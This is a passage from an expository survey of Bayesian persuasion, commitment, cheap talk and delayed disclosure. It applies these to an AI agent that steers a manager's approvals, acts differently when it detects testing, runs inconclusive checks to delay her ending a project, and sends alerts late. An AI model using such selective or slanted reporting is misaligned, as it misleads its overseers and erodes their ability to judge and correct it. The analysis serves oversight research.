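Despite the paper's title, the bound only caps her benefit and doesn't guarantee her anything above the floor. It also assumes that when several rules are equally good for the agent, the agent uses the one she prefers. The model is limited to cases where every bit matters equally and separately to her, the agent sees everything, and the agent wants only guesses of 1. Yachbes and Tardos list partially informed agents, several competing agents and principals with diminishing returns as open problems.

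### Why a committee has no such guarantee

Yachbes and Tardos point out that a principal guessing *n* bits is formally the same as *n* people who read one public report and each make their own yes-or-no choice. Each person keeps the guarantee because her payoff depends only on her own choice. In a vote, her payoff also depends on other people's choices, so this reasoning no longer applies.

Alonso and Câmara give an example with three voters, A, B and C, who decide by simple majority whether to replace the status quo with a new policy. Under the policy, one voter gains 1.1 and the other two each lose 1. Each voter is equally likely to be the one who gains. Without information, each expects to lose 0.3 from the policy, so all three vote no and get 0. If they knew who would gain, the other two would vote the policy down.

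A politician who wants the policy adopted can commission an inquiry that names one of the two losers, chosen at random. If it names C, then A and B each have an even chance of being the winner and an expected gain of 0.05, so they vote yes. Whichever loser the inquiry names, the other two voters form a majority, so the policy always passes and each voter loses 0.3 on average.

All three are rational, know how the inquiry works and would have been better off without it. Each can ignore the report but cannot make the other two ignore it. Step 1 of the proof fails because the group's choice need not be the best one for her.

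Those voters have opposed interests, but Alonso and Câmara show that a majority can lose even when all the voters would agree if they knew the facts. Suppose that out of 100 projects 30 are good, 10 would be late and 60 are unsafe, and that three managers vote by simple majority. Each gets 1 from a good project that goes ahead and 0 from a rejected one. If a bad project goes ahead, the head of engineering loses 1 when it is late and 10 when it is unsafe, the head of finance loses 4 and 5, and the head of sales loses 0.1 and 0.2.

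The agent's best rule uses two favourable reports, both true:

- It reports "this project is safe" about 10 of the good projects and all 10 late ones. Engineering is just willing to approve, sales is happy to, and finance is outvoted.
- It reports "this project is on schedule" about the other 20 good projects and 4 unsafe ones. Finance is just willing to approve, sales agrees, and engineering is outvoted.

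The remaining 56 unsafe projects get an unfavourable report and the committee rejects them. The average payoffs per project are:

| | Projects approved | Engineering | Finance | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's best rule, simple majority | 44% | −0.20 | −0.30 | +0.28 |
| Agent's best rule, unanimity | 37.5% | +0.23 | 0 | +0.29 |
| Full disclosure | 30% | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

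Two of the three managers do worse than if the agent had stayed silent. Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that when approval takes *k* votes, fewer than the whole committee, at most *k* − 1 members can gain from the agent's report. If *k* members gained, the agent could recommend more bad projects and still keep their votes. Under a simple majority rule, the members who gain are therefore always a minority. The others are strictly worse off whenever the agent needs different reports to win over different majorities.

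Unanimity restores the guarantee because every member can veto the project, so the agent has to satisfy all of them with the same report. In the example, the agent can then add only 7.5 late projects on average to the 30 good ones, and even the head of sales does slightly better than under majority voting. Alonso and Câmara prove that every member weakly prefers a stricter voting rule whenever the members rank the states in the same order and would agree if fully informed.

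If the members would disagree even when fully informed, a stricter voting rule draws more information out of the agent but may also block projects that a given member wants. Curello and Sinander reach a compatible result for members whose fallbacks the sender does not know. The sender provides more information when approval takes more votes, and less when the group grows but the number of votes required stays the same.

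A committee might instead promise to reject any project unless the agent discloses everything. Alonso and Câmara doubt that such a promise would last. Once a fairly informative report arrives, a majority prefers to approve, and the minority would struggle to prove in court that the report did not disclose everything.

### What separate messages to each member add

The committees above read one shared report, but an agent that writes to each member separately can get more approvals, even when the members have identical aims. *Information design for weighted voting* (Kerman and Tenev, 2024) studies voters who all want the outcome to match the true state and who vote according to their own posteriors. If each of *n* members has one vote and approval takes *q* votes, the agent's best private messages win approval with probability *p* × (*n* + *q*)/*q*, up to a maximum of 1.

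With three members, a majority rule and the usual prior of 0.3, private reports let the agent get 75% of projects approved, against 60% with a public report. Out of 100 projects, the agent tells all three members "approve" for the 30 good ones. For 45 of the bad ones, it picks two members at random and tells them "approve" and the third "reject". For the other 25, it tells all three "reject". Each member hears "approve" 60 times, 30 of them about good projects, so she is just willing to vote yes. But two votes are enough, so the committee approves the 45 bad projects and is right about only 55 of the 100. A member deciding alone with no report would reject every project and be right about 70.

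In a large committee that decides by simple majority, the approval rate approaches 90%, and the committee is right about 40% of the time. The members could prevent this by comparing messages, which together reveal whether the project is good. Three "approve" messages mean it is good, and two mean it is bad.

Private messages do no better than a public report when some member has a veto, and Kerman and Tenev prove that this is the only such case for voters of this kind. In their shareholder example, an acquisition is sound with probability 1/3 and needs four of seven votes. If one shareholder has three votes and four others have one each, private messages win approval with probability 11/12. If the largest shareholder buys one more vote, he controls the outcome, and the probability drops to 2/3, the same as for a public report.

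More careful voters would also consider when their votes matter. In the three-member committee, a member's vote decides the outcome only when the other two disagree. If she has heard "approve", that happens only for bad projects, so she should vote no. Kerman, Herings and Karos (2024), in *Persuading sincere and strategic voters*, find that the agent can avoid this problem by sending "approve" to one more member than it needs, so that no single vote is ever decisive.

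In a committee of three, that means telling everyone, and approvals fall back to 60%. With five members and three votes required, the agent tells four of them and gets 67.5% of projects approved. The committee is then right on 62.5 projects in 100, still below 70. No member has a reason to vote differently, because no single vote changes the result. In the agent's favourite equilibrium, everyone votes yes whatever the message, which is worse still for the committee, but Kerman and colleagues set it aside as unappealing.

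*Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) gives an example with seven voters in which private messages guarantee victory for the sender's candidate and no public message gives him any chance. The advantage of private messages shrinks when voting yes itself makes a voter worse off. *Pivotal Persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) finds that private messages still raise the chance of approval then, but cannot make it certain if no voter would have voted yes when deciding alone and without persuasion.

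*Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2021) shows that the limit from Bayes' rule can disappear when voters draw conclusions from the closeness of the vote. In its construction, the sender nearly always gives everyone the same accurate message. Occasionally the sender tells almost everyone nothing and gives a few voters the wrong message. A voter who receives a clear message reasons that her vote matters only in a close election, that a close election means most people were told nothing, and that in this case her message is wrong, so she votes against it.

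A voter's belief after seeing her own message still averages to the prior, but her belief conditional on her vote being decisive need not. In a large election, the sender can therefore obtain any outcome it likes in each state with near certainty, even the wrong outcome in every state. In Heese and Lauermann's numerical example, 15 voters are enough. The same messages also allow another equilibrium, in which the majority chooses as if it knew the truth.

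## Whether the agent is bound by its own reporting rule

To reach 60%, the agent has to keep to a rule that it would often do better to break. Under its best rule, it recommends 30 of the 70 bad projects and passes over the other 40. But once it has examined one of those 40, it would get an approval by recommending the project and gains nothing by passing it over. If nothing prevents the agent from doing this, it can recommend all 40, and a manager who can work this out will stop acting on its recommendations.

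### Three versions of the approval example

An agent that commits to a rule the manager knows gets 60% of projects approved, as before.

Suppose instead that the agent can say anything it likes about each project after examining it, and the principal cannot check, a setting known as cheap talk. If one message led to approval more often than another, the agent would send it about every project, good or bad. So in equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given the other's behaviour, every message the agent uses must lead to approval equally often. If that rate were above zero, her posterior would have to be at least 0.5 after every message. But her posteriors average 0.3, so she approves nothing. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves a similar result for any sender who wants a higher action from the receiver whatever the truth.

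Suppose the agent has hard evidence about every project, which it can withhold but not fake. It shows the principal the evidence for the 30 good projects, because that gets them approved. It gains nothing by showing evidence against a project, so when it shows no evidence about one, she infers that the project is bad. She approves exactly the 30 good ones.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this "unravelling" argument in 1981, and it is more striking when quality varies by degrees. In Little's version, quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver's response equals her estimate of it. Suppose the agent disclosed only projects with quality above 0.5. Her estimate after silence would be 0.25, so the agent would rather prove that a project is worth 0.4 than say nothing. Once the agent discloses everything above 0.25, her estimate after silence falls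 to 0.125, and the same reasoning keeps lowering the threshold until the agent discloses everything.

| What the agent can do | Projects approved | Bad projects approved | Decisions she gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to a known rule | 60% | 30 in 100 | 70 in 100 |
| Say anything, with no commitment | 0% | 0 | 70 in 100 |
| Withhold evidence but not fake it, with no commitment | 30% | 0 | 100 in 100 |

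A known, fixed reporting rule makes the agent believable, and the agent can use that to steer the manager. She gains nothing from the commitment in this example, because she is right 70 times in 100 whether or not the agent commits, which is the minimum she is guaranteed anyway.

If the agent's evidence is hard, the principal makes 30 fewer correct decisions when the agent can commit to a reporting rule. Such an agent would promise to withhold proof about good projects. It would prove that 40 of the bad projects are bad and say nothing about the other 60 projects, and the principal would approve those 60 because half of them are good.

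Unravelling also requires her to know that the agent has evidence. This matters most when she approves by default. Suppose the prior is 0.6 and the agent has evidence about only a quarter of projects. Out of 100 projects, it proves that 15 are good and stays silent about the other 45 good ones and all 40 bad ones. Her posterior after silence is about 0.53, so she approves everything.

An agent that chooses its own tests has more room to steer the principal than one that already holds conclusive evidence. Arieli (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, studies a sender who gathers information privately and then decides what to disclose. In the equilibrium it likes best, the sender can still get the payoff it would get with full commitment if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a "punishing" action that the sender never prefers to the actions it is aiming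 for. Rejection is such an action for the manager.

If the agent can run only one test per project and a disclosed result shows which test produced it, the agent picks a test that every good project and 3/7 of the bad ones pass, and shows the principal the passes. She treats silence as a failure and rejects. An easier test would leave her belief that the project is good below 0.5 after a pass, and a harder one would produce fewer passes, so the agent has no reason to change its behaviour and gets its 60%. It may get less if she is unsure of its type. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that in many natural settings, enough uncertainty about the sender's type keeps a sender with limited commitment below its commitment payoff.

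### What cheap talk can still convey

Cheap talk fails completely in the approval example because the agent wants approval for every project. It can work when what the agent wants depends on the facts. The classic model is by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), and *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) sets out a simple case of it. Suppose the manager wants each project's budget to equal what the project needs, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent wants the budget to exceed that need by a fixed amount *b*, its bias. The manager and the agent each lose the square of the difference between the actual budget and the one they want.

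The agent can't credibly report exact needs, because it would add *b* to each, but it can credibly send a coarse report. With *b* at 0.1, it reports "small" when the need is below 0.3 and "large" otherwise, and she sets budgets of 0.15 and 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. When the need is exactly 0.3, the agent would like a budget of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. It prefers the smaller budget when the need is below 0.3 and the larger one when it is above, so it has no reason to misreport.

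The coarse report cuts her expected loss from 0.083 to 0.031. In general, the cutoff is 0.5 − 2*b*, so this kind of report is impossible once *b* exceeds 0.25. A less biased agent can use more categories, but Crawford and Sobel show that the number always has a finite limit.

Commitment would help the principal in this case. The agent's expected loss always equals hers plus *b*², so before it sees any project it wants her to be as well informed as possible. If it could bind itself, it would report every need exactly. Commitment therefore doesn't always harm principals, and its effect depends on which reporting rule the agent would choose.

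Srivastava and colleagues also consider an agent that might know nothing about the project and say whatever moves the budget in the direction it favours. If an ignorant agent would always push for a bigger budget, the manager is worse off than with an agent she knows is informed. If it would push for a smaller one, she can be better off, as long as the agent is not too likely to be ignorant, because an ignorant agent's reports offset an informed agent's exaggeration.

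Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, find that an agent whose payoff depends only on what the principal does can gain credibility by weakening the messages that serve it best. Suppose the manager has to choose between plan A and plan B, each right with probability 0.5, and adopts a plan only if she is at least 80% sure of it. The agent gets 2 if she adopts A, 1 if she adopts B and 0 if she adopts neither. It can't credibly report which plan is right, because if she believed it, it would always say "A". Suppose instead that it says "A" whenever A is right and in a quarter of the cases where B is right, and otherwise says "B". After "A", she is 80% sure of A and indifferent between adopting it and doing nothing. If she then adopts A half the time, and always adopts B after "B", both messages are worth 1 to the agent and it has no reason to misreport. With commitment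 it could have averaged 1.625.

On the graph of the agent's payoff against the principal's posterior, a committed agent can join any two points with a straight line, but an uncommitted agent can use only horizontal lines, because every message it sends must give it the same payoff. The uncommitted agent's best payoff is therefore the graph's quasiconcave envelope, the smallest function on or above the graph that has no dips. In the approval example, the graph is a single upward step, which has no dips, so the envelope at a prior of 0.3 is 0. The concave closure there is 0.6, so commitment raises the agent's payoff by 0.6.

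In the earlier example with four plans, by contrast, every message that names a plan leads the principal to adopt a plan, so the agent can succeed every time without any commitment.

*Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) shows that with two states, an agent whose preferences depend slightly on the state can still get the payoff given by the quasiconcave envelope, though some other equilibria do not survive. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that for such agents, barring coincidences in the payoffs, commitment is valuable exactly when a committed agent gains from randomizing. The approval example meets this test because there are only two kinds of project and the agent has to treat some bad projects differently from others.

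### An agent that is bound only some of the time

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender whose announced rule produces the report with some probability, called credibility. Otherwise, the sender chooses the report after seeing the state. The receiver cannot tell whether the report came from the rule or was chosen by the sender.

Let *x* be the credibility of the agent in the approval example.

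1. When the rule does not bind, the agent recommends every project.
2. When the rule binds, the agent recommends every good project and a share *b* of the bad ones. Overall, it recommends a share 1 − *x* + *xb* of the bad projects.
3. The manager approves recommended projects only if this share is at most 3/7, which means that *b* can be at most 1 − 4/(7*x*).
4. Since *b* can't be negative, this is possible only if *x* is at least 4/7, or about 57%.

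Above that level, the agent still gets 60% of projects approved. It makes up for the unbound reports by announcing a stricter rule, recommending only 29% of bad projects when *x* is 0.8. Below that level, even a perfectly honest rule can't make up for them, and approvals drop from 60% to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues call this a collapse of trust and show that one can occur at some prior and some level of credibility whenever commitment has any value to the sender. At an approval threshold of 0.9, the agent would need to be bound about 95% of the time to get any projects approved.

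The pattern changes when the agent can present hard evidence. The next table applies a model from *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) to the approval example, under the paper's assumption that an agent with a good project proves it whenever doing so does not lower the agent's payoff.

| Reports bound by the rule | Approved if the agent can say anything | Approved if it can only withhold evidence | Correct decisions with hard evidence |
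|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% | 100 in 100 |
| 50% | 0% | 30% | 100 in 100 |
| 60% | 60% | 30% | 100 in 100 |
| 80% | 60% | 54% | 76 in 100 |
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 70 in 100 |

If the agent can say anything, the manager is right 70 times in 100, whatever share of reports is bound by the rule. If the agent can report only hard evidence, she learns everything until that share reaches 70%, and then learns less as it rises further.

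A principal sometimes does best when the agent is only partly credible. In the main example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state commissions a central bank report to attract investment from a firm. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment (2) if it is at least 75% sure the economy is good, none if it is more than 75% sure the economy is bad, and a small one (1) otherwise. A fully credible bank sends a good signal in 75% of good economies and 25% of bad ones. The firm then invests 1.5 on average, and its expected profit is 1/4, the same profit it would expect without the report.

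If the bank is independent only two thirds of the time, that report is no longer convincing, so the leader asks for a fully revealing one. The firm then invests 4/3 on average, and its expected profit rises to 1/3. If the bank's credibility is any lower, the leader does best by telling the firm nothing, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4 again. The principal cannot gain in this way in the approval example, because the agent's unfavourable reports already reveal the truth and it has nothing more to concede.

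### A laboratory test

Fréchette and colleagues tested their model with 384 New York University undergraduates. The figures come from the 2019 working paper of the same title. A computer drew a ball from an urn holding two blue balls and one red one. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The game is the approval example with a prior of 1/3.

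The sender first published a rule for sending messages about each colour. She then saw the ball and could secretly revise the rule. The computer used the published rule rather than the revised one with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, and both players knew this probability. At 100% there was no revision. In half of the treatments senders could say anything, and in the other half they could withhold the colour but not misstate it. Each subject kept one role for 25 paid rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten.

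The researchers measured how informative the senders were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make.

| | Published rule used 20% of the time | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can say anything: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Can say anything: observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Can only withhold: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Can only withhold: observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

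As the theory predicts, commitment made senders more informative when they could say anything and less informative when they could only withhold information. Senders also broke their promises, again as predicted. In the treatment with 80% commitment where senders could say anything, the published rules had an informativeness of 0.43 and the secret revisions 0.02. Receivers seemed to anticipate this, since the published rule strongly affected their guesses at 100% commitment but hardly at 20%.

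The sizes of the effects did not match the theory. With full commitment, it should not matter whether senders can lie, but they were more than twice as informative when they could not (0.77 against 0.34). Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders behaved as if nobody would hold them to their published rules. These senders lied too often to be convincing when lying was allowed, and revealed too much when they could only withhold information.

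This suggests that people who slant reports often fall short of the theoretical maximum, and that ruling out false statements protects the receiver more than the theory predicts. It is weaker evidence about an AI agent, because the students had 25 rounds to find a good rule, while training can adjust an agent's behaviour over a very large number of trials.

### Substitutes for commitment

An agent can sometimes get the benefits of commitment even when the principal sees only how often it sends each message. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies a sender who can secretly change the reporting rule but must send each message as often as promised. If the manager expects the agent to recommend 60 projects in 100, it can't recommend 70 without her noticing, but it could replace good projects with bad ones among the 60.

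Whether the agent would do so depends on its payoffs. Lin and Liu's used-car dealer, with 30% good cars, loses less by keeping a good car than by keeping a bad one. He would fail the good cars and pass bad ones in their place, so buyers ignore his ratings and he sells nothing. A school with the same proportion of able students prefers to place the able ones, so it has no reason to swap and its grades work as well as if it were fully committed. An agent that cares only about the number of approvals gains nothing by swapping, so the 60% rule is credible. But if it gained even slightly more from getting a bad project approved than a good one, perhaps because bad projects took less work, the manager could not trust its recommendations.

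Reputation is another substitute for commitment. Suppose the agent reports on a long series of projects, the manager learns afterwards whether each was good, and she permanently ignores the agent once it recommends a bad one. A false recommendation gains the agent one approval now but loses it an average of 0.3 approvals on each later project. The agent therefore does better by reporting honestly if the expected number of later projects is at least 3.3.

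But reputation of this kind can't support the 60% rule. The manager will act on recommendations only if the agent passes over some bad projects, and the agent will do that only if it does at least as well as it would by recommending them. Let *V* be the highest average approval rate the agent can sustain. It can expect at most *V* in the future after any project, plus at most one approval now if the project is good and none if it is bad. Good projects are 30% of the total, so *V* can't exceed 0.3. If the manager checks each case and judges each report on its merits, an agent that relies on reputation can therefore get no more than it would by being candid. Less detailed feedback may help the agent, and Lin and Liu cite work by Best and Quigley on how coarse feedback about past states can substitute for commitment.

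Reputation can also make reports worse. Little describes an adviser who shares the receiver's aims and either knows the right policy or knows nothing. When he knows nothing, he admits it if he doesn't care what people think of him, but guesses if he cares enough about seeming competent.

### Whether AI agents can commit

The theory requires the agent to stick to a reporting rule and the principal to know that rule. An AI agent may be better than most human advisers at sticking to its rule. Little doubts that full commitment is realistic in most conversations between people, since a speaker can decide what to say at the last moment. A model with fixed weights also decides at the last moment, but its choices follow from the same weights every time, so they are already part of its reporting rule.

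The manager also has ways to learn the rule. Many copies of the agent run on the same weights, so other firms' experience with it is evidence about how it will behave in hers. She can log every report and compare it with how the project turned out. She can also test the agent on old projects whose quality she already knows, which she couldn't easily do with a new employee who might remember them.

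However, learning the rule this way takes a lot of data. If she checks 100 recommended projects and 50 turn out to be good, the standard error is five percentage points, so she can't tell whether the true figure is 50% or 45%. Halving the error takes 400 projects. If the agent stays close to her threshold, she will find it hard to tell which side of it the true figure is on.

Fixed weights bind the agent to a reporting rule, but the principal can't read that rule off the parameters. She can only measure it, and a rule she has measured on one kind of project may not hold for another, or after someone rewrites the agent's instructions.

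Updates weaken the agent's commitment to its reporting rule. If developers keep training the agent on approvals, each round rewards it for recommending a few more of the projects it used to pass over. This is the same incentive that undermines cheap talk, but it acts through training instead of a last-moment decision by the agent. The agent is still close to committed if updates are rare enough for the manager to measure the new rule after each one. If updates come faster than that, her records describe an earlier version of the agent, and she should treat its reports more like cheap talk.

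If an agent can tell when it is being tested, its test results describe only some of its behaviour. Suppose, as in the partial-commitment model, that the agent follows its tested rule on a share *x* of real projects and recommends all the others. If the principal knows *x*, she is safe, because she can act on recommendations when *x* is above 57% and the tested rule is strict enough, and ignore them otherwise. If she assumes the agent always follows the tested rule, she may approve projects that are more likely bad than good, and can end up worse off than if she had ignored the agent.

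## Repeated reports and delayed decisions

The approval example assumed that the manager reads one report and decides immediately. But an agent that runs projects reports repeatedly, and the manager can often delay a decision until she has heard more.

### Many reports about one project

Suppose the agent reports on the same project every day and stops as soon as the principal approves it. The approval rate is still limited to 60%, as with a single report, because no report changes her belief on average, so her belief when the reports stop still averages 0.3.

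Bayes' rule also limits how much her belief can swing about along the way. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, measure each change of belief by its square, and measure uncertainty at a belief *p* by *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 0.5 and zero when she is certain. They show that the expected sum of the squared changes equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

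1. Let her belief be *p* before a report and *q* after it. By Bayes plausibility, *q* averages *p*.
2. The squared change is *q*² − 2*pq* + *p*². Since *q* averages *p*, this averages to the mean of *q*² minus *p*².
3. Her uncertainty goes from *p* − *p*² to *q* − *q*². The average fall is also the mean of *q*² minus *p*².
4. The same holds for every later report. Adding them up, the expected total movement equals her starting uncertainty minus whatever uncertainty she expects to have left at the end.

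If the principal's prior is 0.3, the squared changes in her belief can't add up to more than 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average, and they reach 0.21 only if she ends up certain. The agent's best rule moves her belief to 0.5 in 60% of cases and to 0 in the rest. The average total is then 0.06, which leaves 0.15 of the initial 0.21 of uncertainty.

A single project can exceed the limit. If her belief goes from 0.3 to 0.6, back to 0.2 and then to 1, the squared changes add up to 0.89. A project can also fall far below the limit, since a climb from 0.3 to 1 in 70 equal steps adds up to only 0.007. Augenblick and Rabin point out that the unsquared changes have no such limit, so an agent could keep moving her belief back and forth in tiny steps indefinitely.

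### Excess movement as a test of updating

Someone whose beliefs keep swinging but never settle is probably updating wrongly. To test for this, Augenblick and Rabin add up the squared changes in a person's stated probabilities and divide the sum by the total fall in that person's uncertainty. With enough data, the ratio should be close to 1 for someone who updates correctly. It tends to be higher for people who overreact to news or neglect the base rate, and lower for people who underreact or cling to their first view. The tester doesn't need to know what evidence the person saw or what it meant.

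One project rarely provides enough data for the test. One of their formulas implies that a Bayesian with a prior of 0.3 has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.5, and reaching that total would take 16 swings between 0.2 and 0.6. Pooling many projects makes the test much more sensitive. Their rule of thumb is to use data with a total movement of at least 3, which a manager would reach after about 15 projects followed to their outcomes.

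Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of data, and the figures here come from the paper's 2019 version:

- In a forecasting study, 3,408 volunteers gave and revised probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their beliefs moved 20% more than they should have. Those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half as well.
- The baseball site FanGraphs uses an algorithm to estimate each team's chance of winning after every play. Its estimates moved about 7% too little.
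- Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, or about 1% once the researchers removed very small trades.

The forecasters' pay did not depend on their accuracy, so some of the excess movement in their forecasts could come from careless reporting. But Augenblick and Rabin calculate that random error would have to be implausibly large to explain all of it.

The test can't detect steering. A manager who faces the agent's best rule and updates correctly will pass, although half of the projects she approves are bad. A manager who is wrong about how the agent produces its reports, but updates correctly from that mistaken belief, will also pass unless the tester adds the true outcome to the end of each record.

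Splitting one report into many small ones has no effect on a manager who updates correctly. It may work on real people, though. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

### A hundred separate decisions

The limit of 0.21 applies to a single question. Every new project brings its own uncertainty, so the agent can steer the principal again with each one. The table shows an agent that reports on a series of independent projects, each good with probability 0.3, and uses its best rule throughout. The ranges are one standard deviation either way.

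| Projects | Approved | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions with a candid agent | Expected cost at $10,000 per wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% chance | 30% chance | 0 | $3,000 |
| 100 | 60 ± 5 | 30 ± 5 | 0 | $300,000 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 ± 49 | 3,000 ± 46 | 0 | $30 million |

With one project, the manager runs a 30% risk of a wrong decision. With 100 projects, she is almost sure to do much worse than she would with a candid agent, and the chance that she makes fewer than 20 wrong decisions is about 1%. Her guarantee still holds, because she would also expect 30 wrong decisions if she rejected everything.

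The agent can't raise the average above 60 approvals per 100 projects by bundling projects together or spreading reports over time. Whatever the principal reads about the other 99, her belief that any one project is good still averages 0.3. Checking how earlier projects turned out doesn't help her either. She will find that about half of the recommended ones were good, as she already expected, and she will learn nothing about the next project because the projects are independent.

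### When the agent wants her to wait

In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) study a principal who decides when, if ever, to take a single irreversible action, such as a regulator who can recall a drug. Public news arrives as she waits. An agent wants her to act later than she would choose to, and it can run tests on something neither of them knows, such as whether the drug is harmful. It can design each test as it likes, but it must publish every result and can't commit in advance to particular tests.

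The manager is in a similar position when she decides whether to end a project that an AI agent is running. Suppose the agent is running 100 projects, 30 of them good, and she can end any of them at the start of either of two months. An ended project can't be restarted and earns her nothing more. In the first month, a good project earns her 1 and a bad one loses her 1. By the second month customers depend on the projects, so a good one earns her 2 and a bad one loses her 6. The agent gets 1 for every month that a project runs.

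Orlov and colleagues' own two-period example works backwards from the end, and the same reasoning applies here:

1. In the second month, she keeps a project only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. The agent's best report brings her to exactly 75% for the projects she keeps, so she gains nothing from it.
2. She foresees this in the first month, so the prospect of a later report gives her no reason to wait. She keeps a project only if it is at least 50% likely to be good.
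3. The agent therefore exposes 40 bad projects at the start, which leaves 30 good and 30 bad. A month later it exposes another 20, which leaves 30 good and 10 bad.

Orlov and colleagues call this "pipetting". Each time the principal is about to act, the agent reveals just enough information to keep her from acting. The agent would do better if it could commit to revealing everything after one month. The principal would then keep all 100 projects, losing 40 in the first month and earning 60 in the second.

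| What the agent does | Months of running time it gets | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Reports nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Reveals a little each month | 100 | 0 |
| Is bound to reveal everything after one month | 130 | 20 |
| Reveals everything at the start | 60 | 90 |

The agent and the principal both prefer the binding promise to pipetting, but unless something enforces the promise, the principal has no reason to believe it, because once the second month arrives, the agent gets more running time by not exposing 10 bad projects.

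The promise becomes credible if the agent's interests are close enough to hers. Suppose the agent is also harmed when a bad project fails in front of customers, and this harm outweighs its gain from the extra month. It then wants to expose every bad project before the second month. She knows this, so she keeps all 100 projects running and gets her 20.

In the full model, which has no final date, both patterns can occur in one relationship. While the conflict is large, the agent runs a test whenever the principal is about to act. The result either proves that the drug is harmful, and she recalls it, or reassures her just enough to wait. In this phase her expected payoff is the same as it would be without the agent. If the drug survives enough of these tests, she becomes confident enough to wait for a conclusive one. The agent then stays silent until the date when it would itself want to withdraw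 a harmful drug, and reveals everything. She does better than she would alone, but she learns the truth later than she would like. Orlov and colleagues find that she is willing to wait for the conclusive test over a wider range of beliefs when the two sides' interests are closer and when the truth matters more to the decision.

Requiring the agent to publish everything it finds does not solve the problem, because the agent in this model already does so. The problem comes from its choice of tests, which have little chance of finding a fault. The same outcome can arise when the agent already knows the answer, as long as its tests are credible. Orlov and colleagues suggest treating a long run of inconclusive tests as a warning sign. The manager might see this pattern in an AI agent that answers each of her doubts about a project with another small check that the project passes.

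They also suggest that drug companies hand trials to outside research organisations partly to make their promise of future testing believable. An audit fixed in advance could do the same for an AI agent's project. In the example, an audit after one month is worth 20 to the manager and gives the agent 30 more months of running time than pipetting, so the agent would welcome it. An audit at the start is worth 90 to her, but the agent would resist it.

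The agent may not need outside help to reach the outcome it would get with a binding promise. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) finds, in a different model, that a sender who weakly prefers delay can reach that outcome without binding its future reports, although it may have to tell the receiver more than just to continue. A manager would therefore be unwise to rely on the agent's inability to make binding promises to limit its influence.

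### When the agent wants her to act

The result reverses when the agent wants the principal to act sooner than she would, for example to launch a product. She expects the agent to tell her more, and she loses almost nothing by waiting a moment for the next report. The agent can't commit to staying silent, so it does best to disclose everything at once. Orlov and colleagues show that immediate full disclosure is always an equilibrium of their model, and under some conditions the only one. The agent can even end up worse off than if it had no information to offer, because a principal who would have acted immediately now waits to learn more.

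The 60% rule has the same problem, since it assumes that the manager decides right after one report. If she could wait for certainty without losing anything, and the agent preferred a prompt approval to a long wait, the agent might have to reveal the truth, and she would approve only the 30 good projects. Her ability to wait gives her leverage over an agent that wants a quick decision, but not over one that benefits from delay. The same agent may therefore be more candid about a project it wants started than about one it wants continued.

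### Late alerts

In the examples so far, a project is good or bad from the start. *Beeps* (Ely, 2017) studies a sender who watches a situation change and decides when to report it. In the paper's example, a worker stops to check her email once she thinks it likely enough that a message has arrived. The sender wants her to keep working and controls the beep that announces new mail.

Suppose faults develop in a project at random, on average once every ten weeks. The project earns the manager 1 a week while it has no fault and loses her 1 a week once it has one, so she ends it when she is more than 50% sure it has a fault. The agent wants it to run for as long as possible. With no alerts, her estimate of the probability of a fault reaches 50% after 6.9 weeks and would keep rising, so she ends the project then.

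The agent does best to send every alert exactly 6.9 weeks late. No alert can arrive during the first 6.9 weeks, and the principal's belief that the project has a fault climbs to 50%. After that, the absence of an alert means that the project had no fault 6.9 weeks earlier, so her belief stays at 50% and she keeps the project running until an alert comes.

| Alerts | Average weeks the project runs | Of which with a fault | Her payoff |
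|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Immediate | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 6.9 weeks late | 16.9 | 6.9 | 3.1 |

Late alerts keep the project running for ten more weeks on average than no alerts, but the principal gains nothing from them, because once her belief reaches 50%, she is as likely to lose 1 as to gain 1 in each further week. The agent could instead report some faults immediately and skip others at random, but a formula in Ely's appendix implies that this would keep the project running for at most about 11.7 weeks.

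Every alert in this example is true, and she knows about the delay. An agent that rechecked each fault for several weeks before reporting it would produce the same record, whether or not anyone intended the delay. Her guarantee depends on knowing how long the delay is. If she believes it is 6.9 weeks and it is really 12, she will keep running projects that are 70% likely to have a fault. Her average payoff falls to −2, compared with the 3.1 she would get with no alerts.

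## Principals who misjudge the agent, the odds or the meaning of the facts

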